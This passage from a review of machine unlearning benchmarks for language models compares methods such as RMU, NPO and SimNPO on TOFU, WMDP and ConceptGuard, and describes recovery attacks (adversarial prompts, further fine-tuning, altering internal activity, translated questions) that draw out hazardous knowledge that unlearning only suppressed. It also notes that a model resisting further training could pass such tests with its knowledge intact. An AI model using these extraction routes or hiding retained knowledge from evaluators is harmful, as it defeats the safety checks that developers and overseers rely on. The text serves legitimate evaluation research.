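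A retain-only model, which Kale and Harris fine-tuned on the benign half alone, scores 0.62, twice RMU's score. Their conclusion that current methods fail to improve separation in any meaningful way is a bit harsh, since RMU raised the score from −0.06 to 0.31, a little over half of the distance to the retain-only model. But the RMU model is still far from that target, and it is more harmful than the original Llama was before fine-tuning.

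On Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion weights, the smallest model tested, RMU and SimNPO are nearly tied at 0.26 and 0.25, while UNDIAL scores 0.02 and gradient ascent 0.01. UNDIAL's much better result on Llama might be due to Llama's size, as Kale and Harris suggest, but the two models also differ in developer and training. The versions of Qwen 2.5 with 7 and 32 billion weights allow a fairer comparison of sizes, and separation was limited on those too.

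The results change little when all 68 concepts count equally, so that cybersecurity has no more influence than a rare concept. RMU still leads on Llama, with 0.36, and SimNPO is slightly ahead of RMU on the small Qwen model, with 0.32 against 0.30. A smaller forget set raised separation slightly, mostly because the retain set then had more influence on training.

#### Differences between concepts

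Kale and Harris found that the separation of harmful from benign uses depends more on the concept and the model than on the method. No concept was reliably easy to separate. On Llama, social engineering was among SimNPO's three best concepts but among RMU's three worst. Automation was one of the best concepts for both methods on the small Qwen model and one of the worst for both on Llama.

Some of this is probably noise. Part of the analysis includes concepts with as few as 15 pairs. If single scores had a standard deviation of 0.4, which is plausible on a scale from 0 to 1, the margin of error for separation on such a concept would be about

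1.96 × √(2 × 0.4² / 15) = 0.29

which is nearly as large as RMU's whole score. With 50 pairs it would be 0.16. The finding also doesn't mean that any method will do, because RMU and SimNPO beat gradient ascent clearly on both models. It does mean that an average over 68 concepts is a poor guide to how a model will behave on the one concept a developer is worried about.

#### A later method

Researchers have already started to use the benchmark. Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, records the model's internal activity on benign questions and finds the main directions, V, along which that activity varies. The method then multiplies every change to the weights by

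P = I − VVᵀ

which removes the part of the change that would act on those directions. Benign activity that lies entirely along them passes through the edited layer exactly as before.

On Qwen3.5-4B, one version of the method cut the rate of harmful compliance on paired questions from 22.5% to 3.9%. On Google's Gemma 3 4B, the rate fell only from 30.6% to 23.3%. Accuracy on the matching benign questions stayed at 100% for both models. These rates can't be compared with the separation scores in the table above, but the gap between the two models fits the finding that results depend heavily on the model.

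### Reasons for caution

The two halves of the data still differ in style, which is a weakness. Kale and Harris name GPT-3.5 as the source of the harmful half. That may be a mistake, because Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), who appear to have created the source collection, describe harmful responses written by Zephyr-7B in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*. Either model is much weaker than GPT-5. The halves are well matched in length, at 198 and 212 words on average. Unlike the ROUGE scores, the judge offers some protection against a method that learns only the style, since a harmful answer in GPT-5's style should still get a high harm score.

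The test questions come from the training responses, one from each, so the test mainly measures memorisation, as Kale and Harris acknowledge. A new harmful request on the same concept might get a different result. Tests on PKU-SafeRLHF have included new requests since 2023, so this test is a step back.

The original Llama scores only 0.26 for helpfulness on ordinary questions such as how to protect data, which is oddly low for a competent chat model. One likely reason is that responses were cut off at 375 tokens. The original tends to write longer answers, while the fine-tuned models had learned to write answers that fit. GPT-5.4 may also give higher scores to answers that resemble those of the closely related GPT-5. ConceptGuard's helpfulness score therefore partly measures how well a model learned the retain set, and the original model's separation of 0.18 probably understates how well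 it distinguishes benign uses from harmful ones.

The ranking of the methods is also uncertain. Most settings were defaults, but RMU was tuned with a small search over layers and values of its main settings, which may have helped it. UNDIAL was trained with ten times the standard learning rate. The paper mentions three random seeds in one place and a single run per setting in another, so it isn't clear how much the scores would vary between runs.

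The most important limitation for safety is that the harmful material was added by fine-tuning, and added knowledge is often easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining. The fine-tuning also undid Llama's existing safety training, raising its harmfulness from 0.08 to 0.65, so a method could do well by restoring the old refusals without removing the new material. ConceptGuard has no recovery test that would reveal this.

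### What the refusal-trained model shows

Kale and Harris also fine-tuned the original Llama to refuse harmful requests. They trained it on all the benign responses and on the harmful requests paired with short refusals by GPT-5. It scored 0.43, better than any of the four unlearning methods.

The comparison is unequal because the refusal-trained model was never trained on the harmful responses, while the unlearned models were trained on them ten times before unlearning. A fair test would start refusal training from the same model, already fine-tuned on both halves. The result doesn't show that refusal training would do better from that starting point.

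It also doesn't show that refusal training removes anything. The judge rewards refusals, so a model can do well on ConceptGuard with all its harmful knowledge intact. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) even argues that the better a model has learned the answers it must withhold, the more precisely it refuses. In its experiments, training a model both to refuse hazardous questions and to predict the hazardous answers balanced safety and utility better than the unlearning and refusal methods it was compared with. If that holds more widely, the model that does best on a test like ConceptGuard might still have all its harmful knowledge.

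The result shows that a high separation score is not evidence of unlearning. It also shows that a developer who only wants better behaviour in ordinary use should try refusal training before more elaborate methods. The argument for unlearning depends on what happens when someone gets past the refusals, which ConceptGuard doesn't test.

Refusal training has a drawback here too. The refusal-trained model scored 0.19 below the retain-only model, although their training differed only in the added refusals. The refusals are unlikely to have made the model more harmful, so it probably became less helpful, refusing some benign questions because they resembled harmful ones. XSTest found the same behavior in other models.

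## Tests of whether removed knowledge can be recovered

A recovery test is an attempt to extract knowledge that unlearning appears to have removed from a model. Such tests are also useful for refusal training, but they matter more for hazardous knowledge. Tricking a model into writing an insult does little harm, and the developer can train the next version to resist the trick. With a dangerous procedure, one successful extraction is enough, because whoever gets it can keep it and share it. The risk is greatest when a developer publishes the weights, since the developer can't take them back and any user can retrain the model.

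Recovery tests are also where unlearning has to prove better than refusal training, which can do just as well in ordinary use.

The tests differ mainly in how much access to the model they require. Some reword a question or translate it into another language, which an ordinary user might do by accident. Others use adversarial prompts, written by people, search programs or other models to bring the material out. Both kinds only require prompting the model. With access to the weights, researchers can also train the model further or alter its internal activity as it answers. WMDP++'s worst-case score combines tests from both levels of access.

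Further training is usually the harshest test. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites an example from Łucki and colleagues in which Zephyr-7B's score on WMDP's biology exam fell from 64.4% to 29.9% after RMU. Training on a handful of examples from the retain set brought it back to 62.4%.

### The Microsoft and UMass Amherst study

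A model can score very well on TOFU's standard measure and still reveal the facts it was supposed to forget. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, using a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 that had learned about all 200 of TOFU's invented authors. The team came from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, and Microsoft Research presented the work in the blog post *Forgotten, or just hidden?* in November 2026.

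The comparison covered six unlearning methods. Four of them, NPO, SimNPO, RMU and AltPO, change the model's weights. AltPO pushes the model away from its original answers, as NPO does, and also trains it towards plausible alternatives. The other two methods leave the weights alone. SPUL adds a learned string of numbers to each prompt, and ICUL adds worked examples with a wrong answer.

NPO, SimNPO and AltPO had a forget quality of 0.919 to 0.999 on all three splits, and RMU had 0.466 to 0.765. SPUL fell from 0.266 on the 1% split to about 0.001 on the 10% split, and ICUL fell from 0.405 to 0.006. Gupta and colleagues interpret this as a collapse as the forget set grows, but forget quality is also a stricter test on larger splits. SPUL's scores imply that its largest gap from the retain-only model shrank from about 0.22 to 0.14 between the same splits.

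Because of these low scores, the recovery tests covered only the four methods that change the weights. They used the 40 questions in the 1% split. A language model wrote adversarial prompts in eight styles and revised those that failed. A judge model, trained on TOFU, scored each response from 0 to 1 for how much of the reference answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a leak. The last three columns of the table are percentages of responses.

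| Method | Forget quality | Average leakage | Most successful style | Least successful style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | not reported | 87.5 | not reported | not reported |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8 | 87.5 | 47.5 |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7 | 85.0 | 50.0 |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3 | 90.0 | 45.0 |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3 | 95.0 | 70.0 |

Taken at face value, unlearning reduced leakage by only 3 to 15 points. The least successful style was multiple choice for every method.

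Some of this recovery is certainly real, because the outputs included details that no model could have guessed. The AltPO model named the literary prize one author had won, in the exact words of the training answer. The NPO model reproduced a long sentence about how another author's parents had shaped his style.

#### What a retain-only model would have scored

The size of the leak is much less certain. Gupta and colleagues used a retain-only model as the reference for forget quality but report no leakage rate for it, so it is unclear how often a model that never saw the facts would score above 0.2 on the adversarial prompts.

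Correct answers could quite often be guesses rather than recovered knowledge. In the paper's featured example, the SimNPO model's output includes the fact that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which is the obvious guess from his name.

The judge also makes mistakes that would count against a retain-only model. One of the researchers read ten responses without seeing their scores and agreed with the judge on seven. The judge gave one correct answer 0.190, just too low to count as a leak, and counted two wrong answers as leaks. In one of these, the model said an author's father was an architect and his mother a journalist, when they were a florist and a game developer. That answer scored 0.739, while the word-for-word answer about the prize scored 0.646.

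That wrong answer has 11 of the reference's 14 words in the same order, so the judge's scores seem to depend on wording as well as facts. A retain-only model has learned TOFU's style from the other authors and would probably write many similar sentences. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.924 between the judge's scores and ROUGE, but this is weak support because ROUGE also rewards shared wording. Ten responses are too few to estimate an error rate, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge.

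It is also unclear how much the adversarial prompts contributed. The plainest of the eight styles, little more than the question itself, led to leaks in 77.5–82.5% of cases, so ordinary questions might have drawn out much of the material too. Forget quality could easily miss these leaks because it doesn't measure what the model writes.

#### Questions in other languages

Gupta and colleagues also translated the 40 questions into seven languages and asked them without adversarial wording. Of 1,116 responses, 33 (2.95%) counted as leaks. As they warn, this rate isn't directly comparable with those for adversarial prompts, because a leak here meant a ROUGE-L score above 0.3, while the adversarial tests used a judge's score above 0.2. ROUGE counts shared words, so a correct answer in Arabic would score close to zero against an English reference. No response in Arabic, Hindi or Japanese counted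 as a leak, compared with 10% of those in German.

The original model's rate in these languages is also missing. That model was trained on the facts in English and may have been unable to reproduce many of them in Hindi even before unlearning.

*Multilingual Amnesia* (2026) avoids these problems by measuring the probability of the forgotten answers in every language, for both the unlearned model and a retain-only model. It tests a version of gradient difference on TOFU in ten languages. After unlearning in English, the forgotten answers had a probability of 0.13 in French, close to the retain-only model's 0.10. But after unlearning in Hindi, the English answers still had a probability of 0.71, compared with 0.09 for the retain-only model. A low leakage rate after unlearning in English is therefore believable, at least for French, but it doesn't mean that forgetting always spreads between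 languages.

### Whether the test teaches the answer

Feng and colleagues argue that many recovery tests are inconclusive because the tests may give the model the information it then appears to recover. If so, some successful unlearning has been mistaken for suppression.

In one experiment, they turned TOFU into 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten for each author, and trained Phi-1.5 further on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Microsoft released Phi-1.5 before TOFU existed, so the model's earlier training can't have covered these authors. Its accuracy still rose significantly on questions it had not been trained on. In a recovery test, such a rise would have looked like the return of removed knowledge.

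The model probably learned how to guess the answers, perhaps from the format or from patterns that distinguish GPT-4's right answers from its wrong ones. Some real information could also have carried over if the two groups of questions shared authors. In any of these cases, a recovery test on TOFU needs a control model that never learned the facts.

Their argument about adversarial prompts starts from a calculation. Choosing one of four answers takes 2 bits of information. WMDP's biology exam has about 1,300 questions, and in an earlier test by Łucki and colleagues, a piece of adversarial text raised an unlearned model's accuracy to about 55%. Storing that many right answers would take about

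1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits

and the adversarial text could hold about 1,500. In principle, then, the text could have carried the answers itself.

This shows only that the text had enough room for the answers. The search for the text used fewer than ten questions, so it is hard to see how it could contain the answers to the rest. A further experiment by Feng and colleagues gives the argument more support. They trained a small Llama model on the exam until it heavily overfit, then searched for text that helped this model answer. When they put that text before questions to the original Llama, which had not undergone unlearning, its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%.

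That gain must have come from the text adding information or helping the model use what it already knew, not from recovering forgotten knowledge. Either way, a recovery score is hard to interpret unless the original model is tested with the same adversarial text.

Another way to rule out re-teaching is to train on some forgotten facts and test on others. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), describes how Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger did this in 2024. The test facts were of the same kind as the training facts but could not be inferred from them. Accuracy on the test facts returned to 88% of its level before unlearning. Training might have improved the models' guessing, but it could not have taught them those facts, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the models.

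*The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* acknowledges that this design is much harder to apply if a model resists further training in general. Such a model could pass with all its knowledge intact.

Recovery tests may overestimate how well unlearning holds up when the removed facts were added after pretraining, according to a summary on the website of MATS, a research training programme. Low leakage on TOFU, which uses added facts, would therefore be weak evidence about whether hazardous knowledge learned in pretraining can be recovered.

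### What counts as a recovered answer

A recovered exam score may not mean that the model can explain anything, even if the test adds no information. Feng and colleagues put adversarial text in front of each question on the biology exam. An unlearned model scored 53.9% when they took its most probable letter as the answer, but only 26.3% when they checked what it wrote. With further training, scores based on letters similarly returned to about the original level, but scores based on the probability of each answer's full text did not, especially after NPO.

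In August 2026, a researcher examined the reasoning behind recovered answers in six unlearned versions of Llama 3 8B. The original model scored 73.2% on the biology exam. Altering the models' internal activity raised the RMU version's score from 28.0% to 53.9% and that of an RMU variant from 34.3% to 57.9%. But among the questions whose answers had changed, the written reasoning supported the correct answer only 40% of the time for RMU and 47% for the variant. In the other cases, the reasoning contradicted the chosen letter, made no sense or didn't support the answer.

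The control suggests that at least half of the recovery was real, even though the reasoning supported fewer than half of the recovered answers. On questions that the same models had answered correctly throughout, the reasoning supported the answer in only 60–63% of cases. Unlearning had damaged the models' writing in general. Recovered answers came with sound reasoning about two thirds to four fifths as often as answers the models had never lost. The samples were small, so these shares are rough.

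The same researcher also trained the six versions on school mathematics problems, which contain no virology to re-teach. The RMU version's biology score rose from 28.1% to 69.5% while its MMLU score fell by three points, which is good evidence that the knowledge had been suppressed rather than removed. The gradient difference version's biology score rose from 26.4% to 54.1%, but its MMLU score also rose, from 24.9% to 54.7%, so the training mostly restored general abilities that unlearning had damaged.

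These results are almost the reverse of Fan and colleagues' on Qwen2.5-14B, where mathematics training undid the unlearning from NPO but not from RMU. A method that passes a recovery test on one model may fail the same kind of test on another.

Letter scores can also make a model look more ignorant than it is. Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, examined public models that had unlearned WMDP's cybersecurity material. It compared the probabilities of the full answers instead of the letters. According to 凤凰网, 14 of the 23 unlearned models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning, although some scored close to 25% by letter. A model without the knowledge would rank the right answer first on only about a quarter of the questions by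 guessing.

The researchers then looked for the cause inside the models. In some, cybersecurity text seems to set off a disturbance that scrambles the rest of the computation, and the methods with the most impressive letter scores work this way. With gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR, the right answer appears partway through the model but is suppressed near the end. In several models, restoring a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state returned some of the right answers to first place. So few neurons could hardly store that knowledge, which had probably stayed in the rest of the model. Shone and Dunlap conclude that most of the methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge.

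Scoring by answer letter overstated how much knowledge was recovered in Feng and colleagues' tests but missed knowledge that remained in Shone and Dunlap's, so neither scoring method is reliable on its own.

The ranking of methods can change with the format too. Feng and colleagues demonstrated this with a measure of memorisation called the adversarial compression ratio:

ratio = length of a text / length of the shortest prompt that makes the model write it

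If a short prompt produces a long text, most of the text must come from the model. One study adapted a measure based on this idea to 100 questions from each WMDP exam and compared Zephyr-7B with its RMU and NPO versions. When the right letter only had to be more probable than the other three, both methods reduced success slightly. When it had to be more probable than every other possible token, both reduced success a lot. When the model had to write out the answer, RMU generally reduced success, but NPO tended to raise it above the original model's level.

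Feng and colleagues propose that a test should add as little information to the model as possible and cover the ways in which people will actually use the model. They want researchers to report how much information a test could have added and to give results for several answer formats. They also recommend measures of memorisation as a strict check. If a model has still memorised text it was meant to forget, unlearning has failed, but finding nothing memorised doesn't prove success.

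They used few methods and only academic benchmarks, and they fairly describe their results as proof that flaws exist. The experiments show that some recovery scores are inflated, but they don't account for cases where unrelated training restores the knowledge.

### Models that never learned hazardous biology

The best control for a recovery test is a model that never had the knowledge. TOFU has such a model, but for a long time hazardous biology did not, because training one means repeating all of pretraining. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, one on ordinary data and others on filtered data, with the same design and the same amount of text.

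The filter first searches each document for specialist terms that a language model collected from WMDP's biology forget set. It keeps documents with fewer than two of these terms. The stronger version drops all the others, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In the weaker version, a small classifier checks the flagged documents in the last part of training and restores the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

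Filtering was compared with circuit breaking, a method related to RMU that scrambles a trained model's activity on the target subject. Circuit breaking lowered scores on the multiple-choice exam slightly more than filtering did. On a cloze version, in which the model doesn't see the options, filtering lowered accuracy slightly more, to chance. Neither safeguard changed general abilities much.

Earlier safeguards for finished models fail within several hundred steps of further training, or fewer. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. Training on harmless Wikipedia articles didn't change the filtered models' exam scores, but it quickly removed the protection from circuit breaking.

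The Wikipedia result helps answer Feng and colleagues' objection. If the models had learned the answers from the articles, the filtered models would have improved too. They didn't, so the knowledge that returned after circuit breaking must already have been in the model.

#### Exams that reward elimination

Tests of filtered models also exposed a weakness in WMDP: a model can gain points on multiple-choice questions by ruling out implausible options or using general test-taking tricks. O'Brien and colleagues therefore used revised sets of the biology questions, including the cloze version, which has no answer options. When they manipulated the filtered models' internal activity to draw out right answers, multiple-choice scores rose surprisingly far but cloze scores did not. They suspect that the models had learned general strategies for multiple-choice questions.

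A model may be able to score above 25% on WMDP without any hazardous knowledge. If so, a recovery test that reports only the multiple-choice score will overstate how much knowledge was recovered.

#### Limits of filtering

A model whose training data was filtered to remove harmful knowledge can still use that knowledge when it is supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions with the help of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and gave the models a passage containing each answer. The filtered models did well, as an assistant might with passages found by a search tool. Filtered models with circuit breaking added mostly resisted this attack, but none of the models withstood further training combined with supplied passages.

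The resistance to training is large only in relative terms. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone able to run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands. They think good training data would be harder to obtain than computing power, though nobody has measured how much data an attacker would need.

The filter's terms came from the same collection of papers that the exam questions draw on, so the filter probably looks more thorough than it would on hazardous biology in general. The models were also small, were not trained as chat assistants, and scored only about 50% on the exam even without filtering.

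Filtering seems to work much less well against harmful behaviour than against harmful knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested models from an earlier project that had filtered out toxic and other harmful text, and found that they didn't consistently resist further training better than unfiltered models. The researchers suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, whereas a model needs no such facts to be abusive or to attempt a harmful request. A filtered model is therefore a good reference for testing whether another model has unlearned virology, but a poor one for testing whether it has unlearned abusive behaviour.

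## How the same methods score on different benchmarks

An unlearning method can come first on one benchmark and last on another, partly because the benchmarks set different tasks.

| Benchmark | Target | Source of the material | Reference for success | Utility measure | Recovery test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Facts about invented authors | Added by fine-tuning | A retain-only model | Nine scores on retained authors, real authors and world facts | None |
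| WMDP | Hazardous knowledge | Pretraining | Chance level on the exam | MMLU and MT-Bench | None in the standard score, though the 2024 paper tried several |
| MUBench | Harmful responses | Training before the test | A meaningful refusal | Twelve datasets, plus two sets of safe prompts for over-refusal | Ten kinds of jailbreak |
| ConceptGuard | Harmful uses of dual-use concepts | Added by fine-tuning | High separation, with a retain-only model for comparison | Three scores on benign material | None |
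| WMDP++ | Hazardous knowledge | Pretraining | Chance level on the exam, with boundary questions unaffected | MMLU and boundary questions | Three kinds of adversarial questioning |

Raw scores mean different things in each row. A forget quality of 0.3 is a pass on TOFU, a separation of 0.3 is about the best result for any unlearning method on ConceptGuard, and an exam accuracy of 0.3 is close to chance on WMDP. Comparing the methods' rankings makes more sense, though studies also differ in their models, settings and data.

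### Testing the metrics themselves

In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) describe a fragmented field. Researchers had introduced RMU only for WMDP, and nobody had set up UNDIAL for TOFU, MUSE or WMDP. The versions of NPO for TOFU and MUSE used different formulas, so two papers could both report results for "NPO" without having tested the same method. Dorna and colleagues built a shared code library with 9 unlearning methods, 16 evaluation measures and three benchmarks (TOFU, MUSE and WMDP). They also released more than 450 models that other researchers can use to test new metrics.

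They used these models to test 12 existing metrics for faithfulness and robustness. A faithful metric gives higher scores to models that contain the relevant knowledge than to models that don't. To measure faithfulness, the researchers trained 60 versions of a Llama model with 1 billion weights. Half were trained on the facts in TOFU's 10% forget set, presented as the original answers, reworded answers or biographies. The other half were not trained on those facts, though some were trained on wrong answers or biographies of celebrities. A metric's faithfulness is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen model from the first half higher than one from the second, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

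A robust metric doesn't change its verdict when someone disturbs the model. The researchers took about 400 unlearned models, made with eight methods, and disturbed them in two ways. They trained each model once through the forget set and compared how much the metric rose with its rise for a retain-only model given the same training:

relearning score = min(1, rise for the retain-only model / rise for the unlearned model)

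If the metric rises by 0.2 for the retain-only model and by 0.4 for the unlearned one, the score is 0.5. The unlearned model picked up the facts twice as fast, which suggests that it still had some of the knowledge and that the metric had missed it. A second test stores the weights at 4-bit precision. This adds no information, so if the metric rises afterwards, it probably missed some remaining knowledge before. The tests excluded models that had lost more than 20% of their utility and models that the metric hadn't counted as unlearned.

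The table shows half of the 12 metrics. The overall score is a harmonic mean of faithfulness and robustness.

| Metric | Faithfulness | Lower precision | Relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorisation | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Probability of a paraphrased answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
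| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Min-K++ (a membership test) | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.61 |

Extraction strength, the winner, is

1 − k/n

where n is the length of the answer in tokens and k is the smallest number of opening tokens the model needs before it completes the rest exactly. A model that needs the first 5 tokens of a 20-token answer scores 0.75. Exact memorisation is the share of tokens that the model predicts correctly when it sees all the correct tokens before them.

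Membership tests, like MUSE's third criterion, are meant to detect whether a text was in the training data. The study's four tests separated the two halves of the 60 models well, but they scored only 0.48 to 0.61 after the change in precision. A good privacy result on MUSE could therefore disappear when someone compresses the model to save memory.

These results don't validate the main scores of TOFU (forget quality) or WMDP (exam accuracy), because neither was among the 12 metrics. The truth ratio in the table is a modified version that measures how strongly a model prefers the right answer. Unlike forget quality, it doesn't compare the model with a retain-only model. Extraction strength also needs a fixed text for the model to complete, which knowledge of a hazardous subject doesn't have.

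### How the scoring changes the ranking

Dorna and colleagues ranked eight methods on TOFU, giving each one 27 tuning trials. They ranked the methods by the harmonic mean of three scores: memorisation (higher means the model remembers less), privacy (how closely the model's membership test results match those of a retain-only model) and utility. In an appendix, they ranked the same models again without the privacy score.

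| Method | Memorisation | Privacy | Utility | Rank with privacy | Rank without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1 | 6 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 2 | 5 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 3 | 7 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 4 (tied) | 2 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 4 (tied) | 4 |
| Training on "I don't know" | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 4 (tied) | 8 |
| DPO towards "I don't know" | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 7 | 3 |
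| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 8 | 1 |

Gradient difference moves from last to first and SimNPO from first to sixth, although the models are the same. A model unlearned with gradient difference appears to know far less about the facts than one that never saw them, which counts against the method in the privacy score but in its favour in the memorisation score.

If the aim is to resemble a retain-only model, the ranking without privacy is clearly wrong. The retain-only model has a memorisation score of 0.31 and a utility of 0.99, and their harmonic mean of 0.47 would rank this ideal result below six of the eight methods. The ranking is less clearly wrong for hazardous knowledge, because a developer who wants a model to be useless for building weapons has little reason to stop unlearning once it matches a retain-only model that can still guess well.

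The tuning may also have affected the result. Dorna and colleagues chose each method's settings by memorisation and utility alone, because a real developer has no retain-only model to check privacy against. They then included privacy when they ranked the methods. Gradient difference ranked first on memorisation and utility but lost that place once privacy was counted, which its settings had not been chosen to protect.

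### Does success on TOFU predict success on WMDP?

The *OpenUnlearning* ranking covers only TOFU, even though the library supports WMDP. Two papers from 2026 ran the same methods on both benchmarks.

Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *TULIP*, first examined which layer determines a model's next word. They took a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on all of TOFU's authors and copied its internal activity at one layer into a retain-only model. The retain-only model predicted 61% of the tokens in the forgotten answers on its own, and all of them with the copied activity. The activity at that layer therefore already determined the answer, and the later layers only read it out. The layer at which this happened varied widely from token to token, whereas RMU acts at the same layer for every text.

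Their method, TULIP, therefore picks a layer for each token. It looks for the earliest layer from which the forgotten token stays the model's top choice, then minimises

cos²(h, w)

where h is the activity at that layer and w is the direction that makes the model write the token. A second term keeps activity on the retain set close to what it was.

The table compares TULIP with five older methods. One of them, LUNAR, steers the model's internal activity on forget questions towards the pattern it shows when declining to answer. The TOFU columns give forget quality on Llama 3.1 8B, where higher is better. The WMDP columns give exam accuracy in percent on Zephyr-7B, where lower is better down to 25%.

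| Method | TOFU, 5% split | TOFU, 10% split | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | not reported | not reported | 64.7 | 42.7 |
| Gradient difference | 0.00 | 0.00 | 49.8 | 27.7 |
| NPO | 0.24 | 0.00 | 50.2 | 36.1 |
| SimNPO | 0.04 | 0.00 | 46.0 | 26.8 |
| RMU | 0.14 | 0.04 | 45.2 | 34.9 |
| LUNAR | 0.54 | 0.16 | 55.3 | 40.8 |
| TULIP | 0.89 | 0.72 | 37.0 | 26.7 |

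LUNAR is the best of the older methods on both TOFU splits and the worst on both WMDP exams. SimNPO fails on TOFU but does nearly as well as TULIP in cybersecurity. A rank correlation puts a number on this:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

Here n is the number of methods and d is the difference between a method's two ranks. The correlation ranges from 1 for identical orders to −1 for opposite orders. For the five older methods, the correlation between the 5% split and WMDP is −0.6 in biology and −0.9 in cybersecurity. Adding TULIP, which ranks first everywhere, brings both correlations close to zero.

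The results for these five methods show no sign that a good TOFU score predicts a good WMDP score, but five methods are too few to show that it predicts a bad one. LUNAR's first place among the older methods is also uncertain, because its score of 0.54 is an average of three runs with a standard deviation of 0.41.

Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Unlearning What Matters*, tested an addition to existing methods. Most words in a sentence don't carry the unwanted knowledge, so Wu and Zhou train only on the tokens that seem to. To find these, they hide the nouns in the question and measure how much the probability of each answer token shifts. They score each token by combining this shift (weighted 0.7) with the model's uncertainty about the token (weighted 0.3), then keep the top 20%. A softer version keeps every token but gives the important ones more weight.

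They applied both versions to gradient ascent, a weighted form of gradient ascent, NPO and RMU, on Llama 2 7B and Qwen3 8B. The ranking of the original four methods on TOFU was again a poor guide to their ranking on WMDP. RMU had the worst forget quality on both models, but came second on WMDP's biology exam with Llama 2 and first with Qwen. The rank correlation between TOFU and the biology exam is −0.6 on Llama 2 and −0.4 on Qwen, while for cybersecurity it is 0.4 on both.

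The improvement from selecting tokens carried over better. Training on only the top 20% of tokens raised forget quality and lowered biology accuracy in all eight combinations of method and model. However, biology accuracy fell by only 0.1 to 2.1 points, which is less than the margin of error of about 2.7 points for a single score on that exam. The softer version also raised forget quality in all eight cases, but biology accuracy rose slightly in three of them. With RMU on Qwen, the logarithm of forget quality improved from −1.43 to −0.12, nearly a perfect score, while biology accuracy rose from 42.4% to 42.6%.

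So a new method can do well on both benchmarks, but a researcher who has only its TOFU score can't assume it will do well on the other. Published results also reflect a selection effect, since people who invent a method and test it on two benchmarks are more likely to publish if it beats other methods on both.

### Four methods across the benchmarks

The next table lists published results for gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and RMU, though not every study tested all four. "Gradient difference" includes ConceptGuard's version of gradient ascent, which also trained on the retain set.

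| Benchmark and model | Score | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|
| TOFU, Llama 3.2 1B (Dorna and colleagues) | Memorisation, privacy and utility | SimNPO, RMU, NPO, gradient difference |
| The same models | Memorisation and utility | Gradient difference, NPO, RMU, SimNPO |
| TOFU 5% split, Llama 3.1 8B (Kim and colleagues) | Forget quality | NPO, RMU, SimNPO, gradient difference |
| WMDP biology, Zephyr-7B (Kim and colleagues) | Exam accuracy | RMU, SimNPO, gradient difference, NPO |
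| WMDP cybersecurity, Zephyr-7B (Kim and colleagues) | Exam accuracy | SimNPO, gradient difference, RMU, NPO |
| MUBench, Llama 2 Chat | Harmful requests refused | Gradient ascent, NPO, RMU |
| MUBench, Llama 2 Chat | Fewest refusals of safe XSTest prompts | RMU, NPO, gradient ascent |
| ConceptGuard, Llama 3.1 8B | Separation | RMU, SimNPO, gradient difference |
| WMDP++ biology, Zephyr-7B | Worst-case accuracy | RMU, SimNPO, NPO |
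| WMDP++ biology, Zephyr-7B | Boundary questions | SimNPO, RMU, NPO |

SimNPO's lead over gradient difference is the most stable result, holding in five of the six rows that include both. The exception is the TOFU ranking without privacy. Even this lead isn't settled, because gradient difference had the higher forget quality in Cong and colleagues' tests on TOFU.

RMU usually scores better than NPO on WMDP and WMDP++, but their order on TOFU depends on the study and the scoring. Within MUBench, the ranking reverses completely between two measures. The model trained with RMU refuses the fewest harmful requests, which is the worst result, and the fewest safe ones, which is the best. RMU hardly changed that model's behaviour. A similar objective also did little to reduce toxic language in Atil and colleagues' tests.

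Gradient ascent's results vary the most between benchmarks. It does best where a benchmark rewards forgetting or refusing and doesn't penalize damage to the model's other abilities. In *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), plain gradient ascent lowered Zephyr's score on the biology exam to 24.7%, tying with gradient difference for the lowest in the comparison. It also lowered the model's accuracy on related MMLU subjects from 60.8% to 24.3%, about what random guessing would score.

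### Why the results disagree

#### Added and pretrained facts

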